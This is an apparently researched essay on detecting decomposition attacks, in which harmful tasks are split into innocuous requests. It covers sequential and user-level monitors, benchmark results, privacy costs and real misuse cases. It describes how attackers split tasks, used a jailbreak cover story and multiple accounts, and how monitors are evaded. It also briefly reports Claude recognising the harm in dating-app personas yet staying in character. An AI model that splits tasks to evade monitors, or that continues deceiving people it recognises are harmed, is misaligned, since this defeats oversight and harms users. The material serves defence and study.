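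Giving the full purpose to the check instead is often better. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tools' outputs, so text from a file or web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. The company processing the complaints could similarly give a checking model the full purpose and the map prompts, but no complaints. This check could detect a sub-task that doesn't fit the purpose, and an employee couldn't manipulate it by writing a complaint. The map calls would receive only the general sentence about managers and anonymity.

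### Monitoring a task step by step

A monitor that reads the whole sequence of requests can connect those that look harmless on their own. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks that include agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version split into parts that look harmless, and these split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

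Each time a new request arrives, the monitor reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor stops the task. The best version, a small model with a carefully written prompt, stopped up to 93% of attacks. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Chen and colleagues report that the monitors also remained effective when an attacker mixed in many unrelated requests.

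Each harmful task has a label marking the part at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. The 93% success rate counts a flag on that part or any earlier one as a success, and a later flag, or none, as a miss. A monitor therefore gets full credit for flagging the first request, even if it is an ordinary web search. It can't do well overall by flagging everything, because the evaluation also uses F1, which penalises false alarms on harmless tasks. But the success rate doesn't show how many flags were justified when the monitor raised them.

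Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark that also scores the timing. It contains about 6,200 agent transcripts. They took 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks from DecomposedHarm, and had the model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate its tool results. They also made a second version of each harmful task with harmless requests mixed in. The other transcripts cover prompt injections and tasks that the agent refuses.

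They tested 17 monitor configurations, which differ in how much of the transcript they read and what they judge. The main measure is AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1. These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

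| What the monitor does | AUC, split tasks | AUC, prompt injection | Split tasks flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the full history and judges the tasks together | 0.96 | 0.52 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the full history and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious quotes from the history, then judges those | 0.95 | 0.99 | 93% | 50% |

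The last two columns cover only split tasks, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Each column uses the threshold that gives its best result, so a monitor may not achieve both figures at the same threshold.

Reading the full history raised the AUC for split tasks from 0.90 to 0.96. An AUC of 0.90 is surprisingly high for tasks whose parts are supposed to look harmless. This may be because Gemma 4 had access to the overall goal when it wrote the agent's replies, and sometimes had the agent act on that goal early. The agent's messages may then have been more revealing than the user's requests.

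Guard models also did fairly well when given the history. Llama Guard 4 had let through nearly all the DecompBench parts when it read each one alone. In the Oxford test, where it received the transcript so far, it scored an AUC of 0.91, or 0.93 with a policy written for the benchmark. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an operator should try giving an existing guard model more of the record before buying a specialised monitor.

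Changing what the monitor judges can matter more than changing how much it reads. On prompt injections, the monitor that judged the tasks together was barely better than guessing. All the injection transcripts contain the malicious text and differ only in whether the agent obeyed it. Asking the monitor about the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.99 and lowered performance on split tasks by less than one point.

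More reasoning helped much less. Asking Gemma 4 to reason step by step made its output 49 to 80 times as long and raised the AUC by at most 0.036. The same change made Qwen3.6 27B slightly worse.

### Early flags and refused tasks

The harm window starts when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and ends when it takes the step that completes the harmful goal. In one simulated data theft that spans 72 messages, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window for split tasks is ten messages. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

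The best monitor in the table did this for 50% of the harmful split tasks, and the best one using Qwen3.6 did it for 54%. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they instead set the threshold beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the first monitor's result fell from 50% to 38%.

Nearly all the lost credit came from flags before the window, while flags after it occurred in at most 3% of harmful tasks. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message but not yet sending it, which their definition of the window excludes. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the labeled window started too late, and one had no reasonable basis.

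An operator who wants to prevent harm might welcome most of these early flags. The same flag can count as a full success in DecomposedHarm and a failure in the Oxford benchmark, so a 93% success rate and a 50% timing score are compatible. The start of each window is also uncertain. A language model labelled it, and a second model chose exactly the same message for only 27 of 40 transcripts.

Flags on refused tasks are harder to justify. The researchers copied harmful transcripts up to the agent's first harmful action, then replaced that action with a refusal. They used the thresholds that allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary harmless tasks. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts because of the agent's earlier preparation. The monitor that judged the tasks together flagged between 82% and 99% with nine of the ten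 models tested. It usually gave the refusal a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently treating it as confirmation that the task was harmful.

A provider may want to know that someone made a harmful request, even if the model refused. But stopping the task after a refusal prevents no harm and uses up reviewers' time. In the complaints pipeline, a refused summary of an assault complaint could trigger the same kind of alarm. The software should record it as a missing chunk that needs another reader, not as misuse.

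These tests used recorded transcripts, so it is hard to judge how the monitors would do against a determined attacker. The researchers had a model reword 40 transcripts of each kind, but it could not change what the agent did. At most five got past a monitor while keeping the harm. The researchers contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent itself is the attacker and can plan its actions around the monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor never caught 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks.

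### Why parallel calls don't suit a running monitor

DecomposedHarm and the Oxford benchmark both use tasks in which one step follows another. Map calls are independent and run at the same time, so they have no natural order. Software could pass the answers to a monitor as they arrive, but the order would depend on incidental things such as server load. The monitor might flag the same file after five answers on one run and 25 on the next.

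The monitor would also rarely finish early. Suppose three of the 28 map answers contain the three details that identify a complainant, and the answers arrive in random order. On average, the monitor must read about 22 answers to get all three details. After 14 answers, there is only an 11% chance that it has them all. If the monitor rereads all the requests and answers so far each time a new answer arrives, it processes about 3.5 million tokens for the map step, 14.5 times as many as reading everything once.

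The timing of checks matters less when map calls have no tools, because they only return text to the operator's software. No manager learns anything until the company releases the summary, so the software can wait for all 28 answers and check them together. The plan and the reduce step are therefore the main points of control. If the map calls can use tools, each action needs its own check before it happens, because an agent that sends emails or deletes records can do irreversible harm in the middle of a task.

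At the reduce step, the operator can check the map answers or the final summary. The map answers contain details that the summary will leave out, so checking them causes more false alarms. But it also lets the operator trace a detail to a particular chunk and remove it before the reduce model links it to others. The final summary is what the managers will read, so it needs a check even if the map answers passed. Checking the collapsed answers is less useful, because collapsing makes details harder to trace and the company won't release that text.

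A pipeline that keeps a running summary makes its calls in order, since each call receives the summary from the one before, so a sequential monitor suits it better. The monitor could read each new version of the summary without rereading earlier ones, because the summary carries forward the details that might combine into something harmful.

Any monitor of the whole sequence reduces privacy because it brings together private text that the developer kept apart by isolating the sub-calls. The record it keeps also needs protection. One solution is to keep that record under the customer's control. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a service that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

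### A recommended arrangement for the complaints file

Before the first run, a personnel officer should approve the purpose, the map form, the prompts and the list of people who will receive the summary. The company's code splits the file the same way each time, so this approval lasts until someone changes one of these four items. The company should then repeat the test on old files described earlier.

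During the map step, ordinary code should reject answers that don't fit the form and record a status for every chunk. A small model should then read each chunk with its answer and look for names, identifying descriptions and signs that the summarising model followed an instruction in a complaint. It should judge what the summarising model did, because the complaints themselves are full of threats and abuse. If the small model costs a tenth as much per token as the main one, this check adds about 7% to the pipeline's cost. Flagged chunks should go to a stronger model or a person while the others continue.

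The most important check comes after the map step, when every chunk has a status. Code can use the pseudonym table to group the details about each complainant, even though the reduce model receives only the word "complainant". It can then count how many people on the staff list fit each group of details. Counting matches directly works even when the traits are related, as with the night workers who all take the same bus.

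The company could require at least 20 employees to match the details given, so that a reader who knows only those details has at most a 5% chance of guessing the right person. About 17 or 18 people match a department and an exact joining year, so the code would replace the year with a broader range and count again.

Code should also group the complaints by the person accused. If three minor complaints concern the same supervisor, they should go directly to a personnel officer with the details intact. The officer can then investigate the pattern without giving the managers or the supervisor a description of the women who complained.

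The count covers only traits on the staff list, so it misses other identifying details, such as a fall on the canteen stairs in June when everyone in the warehouse remembers who slipped. After the reduce step, the company should therefore give the final summary and the staff list to the model that plays a curious manager and have it try to name the complainants. Somebody who knows the departments and already has permission to read the complaints should also read the summary before release. The summary is about 1,000 tokens long, so this takes a few minutes. If either reader identifies someone, the company should make the revealing detail vaguer, rerun the reduce step and repeat both checks. If the second version also fails, the personnel officer should rewrite that passage by hand.

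The company can test these checks on the old files, where it already knows that the original summaries exposed 34 of 100 complainants. Suppose the checks flag 30 of those 34 cases and 6 of the other 66. They catch 88% of the leaks, with a false-positive rate of 9%. Someone should read the four missed cases. If they all involve events that colleagues would remember, for example, the company could add a field to the map form for incidents with witnesses and have a person review every complaint that mentions one.

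## Detecting a split task when its parts arrive as separate requests

The company can hold back all 28 map answers until it has checked them together, but a model provider can't do this when a user sends the parts of a task as separate requests. The provider has to answer or refuse each request within seconds, usually before the later ones arrive. The user can then combine the answers on a private computer, so the provider may never receive the aggregate output, which would be the easiest text to judge.

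A provider receives every part only if the user sends them all to that provider, and even then the user can spread them over several accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse AI rarely use only one platform, and some use different models at different stages of their work.

Even a complete set of parts may not reveal the purpose. OpenAI said that some of the code ChatGPT wrote for a Russian-speaking malware developer was not inherently malicious, and became so only if the developer used it maliciously outside the platform.

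### An espionage campaign made of small tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

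The group had built software around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses or sorting stolen data, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Their software, not the model, kept track of the whole attack and collected results from many sessions.

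Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the following ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

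A provider can therefore catch a split task when many of the parts pass through its own service. But detection came after some of the break-ins had succeeded, and a task with only six parts, like those in DecompBench, would produce far less activity. The group also used a jailbreak, the false story about testing, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the group's success came from the story and how much from the splitting.

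### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". But the same user had Claude write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. Checking a supplier query alone would give no reason to block it, but a review of the whole account could find the briefings.

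In another case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Even so, in a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies for its paid human workers and to make profile pictures.

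Some parts are so ordinary that no filter could reasonably refuse them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but also to extract usernames, remove links and format data for worksheets, which are things office workers ask for every day.

Organised groups can also run thousands of accounts. The best evidence comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Like a decomposition attack, it depends on collecting many answers that look ordinary one at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. TechInformed reports that one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers'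 requests.

Stolen credentials make it even harder to tell from an account who is asking. One activist hacker in Anthropic's 2026 report worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

All these are cases that a company caught, so they can't show how many it missed. They do suggest looking at how users organise their work, which a single request reveals little about. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from the rest in how they organise the work, and no longer in technical skill.

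### Judging single prompts and judging users

Brown and colleagues, whose BSD benchmark showed that splitting can extract useful knowledge from guarded models, also tested how well a provider could detect splitting. They split BSD's harmful questions into parts and, for comparison, did the same with WMDP, an older set of questions on hazardous subjects, which leading models almost never refuse to answer. A detector then had to identify the parts from the harmful questions. They repeated the test with jailbreak prompts based on the same two sets.

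These are the AUC scores, where 0.5 means guessing:

| What the detector judges | Detector | Parts of a split question | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| One prompt | The same model, trained on such prompts | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One prompt | Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | – |
| A record of the user's prompts | The trained Llama Guard | 0.79 | – |
| A record of the user's prompts | Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | – |

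The untrained guard model was only slightly better than guessing on the parts. Training helped, but the test conditions were favourable because the same model had generated both the training and test prompts. A real provider would receive parts written by other people and other models.

The last two rows come from a stateful defence. Brown and colleagues had the trained guard model score every prompt and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious ones from each user's whole history. When a new request arrived, a model read this list and decided whether to flag the user. The simplest version would reread only each user's most recent prompts, but it would miss older evidence.

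The larger model gained much more from the record than the small one. It was worse than the trained guard model at judging one prompt, but better at judging 30 together, which suggests that finding a pattern takes more general ability than scoring a single prompt. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

Unrelated harmless traffic lowered every detector's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The record of suspicious prompts reduced this problem but did not remove it. One likely reason is that anyone who sends hundreds of prompts will have a few that look odd. The researchers also used artificial users, each assembled from between 10 and 400 prompts, and assumed that the provider could trace all of a person's requests to them.

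Other systems try to compare requests without relying on a stable user identity. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related transcripts from different accounts and sends only the rare suspicious group to a language model, which reads the transcripts together. The monitor caught distributed cyber misuse earlier and more often than a comparable monitor that read transcripts separately, and it added little delay to most traffic. According to the paper, a determined attacker can still complete part of a task. *TwinGate* (2026), another such system, did better than earlier defences in its own tests.

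Grouping by content creates a new kind of mistake. Thirty students with the same assignment may look like one person with thirty accounts.

### Summarising the summaries to find misuse

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic applies map-reduce to oversight. The company introduced the method in October 2024, when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

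The method has two stages, which correspond to the map and reduce steps:

- A model summarises each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effect on the real world.
- A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that best support its conclusion.

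A person reviews the reports the model rates as potentially harmful. If the reviewer agrees that the pattern looks harmful, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations to support its own conclusion. The model also has instructions to flag harm that isn't on its list, and it once flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

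Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 98% complete enough and 96% accurate enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful. At that accuracy rate, a second-stage report that draws on 300 summaries would include about 12 unreliable ones. A few errors shouldn't hide a click farm, but they could matter if the harm depends on two or three details.

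Like the map step in the complaints file, the first stage can also drop details that look trivial alone but reveal a pattern together. Sumers and colleagues say the second-stage reports were highly reliable in practice, but they give no detection rate or false-positive rate. The worst misuse they had found outside deliberate tests was a small amount of advertising spam. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for cyber misuse, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The company's measures against accounts range from a warning to closure.

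Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea outside Anthropic in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 harmful tasks for a computer-using agent, such as disabling a firewall. The four models used as monitors detected an average of 77% of the tasks when they could read the instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. With the actions alone, the average across the paper's results was about 65%. Hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the newer of the two monitors that used it. Tian and colleagues still consider monitoring unreliable.

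The 77% is less impressive than it may seem, because the monitors could read an instruction that was often openly harmful. A provider looking for a split task has no such instruction. The figure also doesn't measure false alarms, since every task was harmful and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Each test concerned one agent doing one task, so CUAHarm doesn't show how well the method finds a pattern across hundreds of a user's requests.

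### 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags when few users are splitting harmful tasks. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 users are doing so, and the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 users correctly and 9,999 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
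| Misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **All users** | **10,089** | **989,911** | **1,000,000** |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out 111 harmless people for each misuser it stopped. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each flag, they would need about 1,680 hours, or roughly ten people working for a month. If the provider repeated the check every month, with a separate 1% chance of a false alarm each time, 11% of harmless users would be flagged at least once in a year.

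A further check on the flagged accounts needs different evidence from the monitor's, such as the full conversations or the user's explanation. With the same evidence, its mistakes probably wouldn't be independent of the monitor's. If one monitor wrongly flags a virology student's questions, the next is likely to flag them too. If the mistakes were independent, a check with the same accuracy would leave 81 misusers and about 100 harmless users, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct.

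The example also assumes a more accurate monitor than the best detector tested on BSD. If the suspicion scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, catching 90% of misusers with 1% false alarms requires an AUC of about 0.995. A detector with BSD's best score of 0.86 would catch only about 21% at that false-positive rate. To catch 90%, it would have to flag about 40% of harmless users, or 400,000 people. Real traffic should be easier than BSD in one respect, because most users never ask about hazardous biology and a monitor can clear them quickly.

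Tests of monitors often contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies groups of accounts that jointly collect a model's answers to copy the model. In its tests, 50 colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each week's data. Among 100,000 real accounts, they would make up 0.05%. A monitor's precision in such a test would therefore greatly overstate its precision in use.

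The provider's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the flag's accuracy. A provider can reasonably use a flag with under 1% precision to choose which accounts get a slower check, but closing accounts or reporting people to the police requires much stronger evidence.

### What monitoring costs harmless users

To connect a user's requests, a provider has to keep some record of them. Like the company's own monitor, this record can combine details that the map calls kept separate. A provider that summarises each call, and then summarises the summaries, could put a complainant's department, town and the year they joined in one report.

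Sumers and colleagues say that Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as it does to the original text. This limits who can read the summaries but doesn't make them less revealing. Broader overviews also need protection, including those from Anthropic's Clio system, which groups conversations from many users by topic. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from such overviews.

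The company could instead ask the provider to agree to keep none of its text. That protects the complainants well but removes the evidence a provider needs to recognise a split task. Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes a platform for life scientists that used such an arrangement to hide its users' requests, and argues that providers need to retain some data to offer advanced biology safely. If the record stays in the customer's own cloud, as in the service described earlier, a monitor can still look for patterns in that customer's requests but can't connect them with requests from other accounts.

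The complaints pipeline could also trigger a false alarm. It sends 28 nearly identical requests in about a minute, and many contain threats or descriptions of assault. A record of the user's 30 most suspicious prompts could include all 28. If the provider suspends the account halfway through, the software should release nothing. The company can reduce the risk by describing the job to the provider beforehand and asking whom to contact if the account is blocked.

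Other harmless users, such as a security tester, medical student or journalist with an individual account, may have no contact at the provider. Even a group chosen because it looks suspicious can be mostly harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider should therefore tell people when it restricts their account and let them appeal to a person. In doubtful cases, it could restrict requests on one subject and leave the rest of the account working.

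### Remedies when requests can't be linked

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) model a provider that can't link an attacker's requests. They prove that, in this model, the provider can't reliably stop harmful split tasks while rarely blocking harmless users who want the same help. The proposed remedies therefore add information or control that the requests don't supply.

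**Verified identity.** If every account belonged to a known person, a provider could read that person's requests together. Anthropic can already require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as the resale of access, and it bans those who fail to do so. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people the inconvenience. However, verification doesn't help if a criminal uses a real customer's stolen key, and Anthropic has investigated a group that found ways to pass identity checks at other companies. A dissident or a whistleblower may also have good reason to stay anonymous, and some honest users have no accepted documents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy.

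A milder option is to make new accounts expensive. A deposit of $20 would hardly affect someone who needs one account, but 20,000 accounts would cost $400,000. A state could pay that, and criminals could use stolen cards. The deposit may also be too much for a student in a poor country.

**Authorised access.** A provider can reserve its most dangerous help for people it has approved. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably tell what a specialist intends. Approved researchers would face fewer refusals, and the provider could be stricter with everyone else.

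But a credential doesn't show what someone intends. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher at a credible institution was planning experiments that could have made bird flu more dangerous. Approval also tends to favour large institutions over independent researchers and small companies. The provider can limit this unfairness by restricting as little as possible. Withholding one essential piece of knowledge may be enough, as with the complainant's town, but only if the provider knows which piece is essential and people can't get it from another model.

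Sun and colleagues also suggest controlling what happens to an answer after the model produces it. A provider could, for example, run an agent's code in its own environment and check each action before it affects anything outside. This would give the provider evidence that isn't in the requests, and it suits agents that act through software. It does little to control written advice, which a reader can copy or remember. Customers would also have to move more of their work, including private data, onto the provider's systems.

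**Sharing between providers.** Only this remedy deals directly with a task split between companies. Anthropic told other AI companies what it had found about the dating apps, because their models had done part of the work. Routine sharing would let providers connect requests that none of them could connect alone. It would also spread private information about users, most of whom have done nothing wrong if the flags are as imprecise as in the example above. A harmless person could then be cut off from several models because of one mistaken flag.
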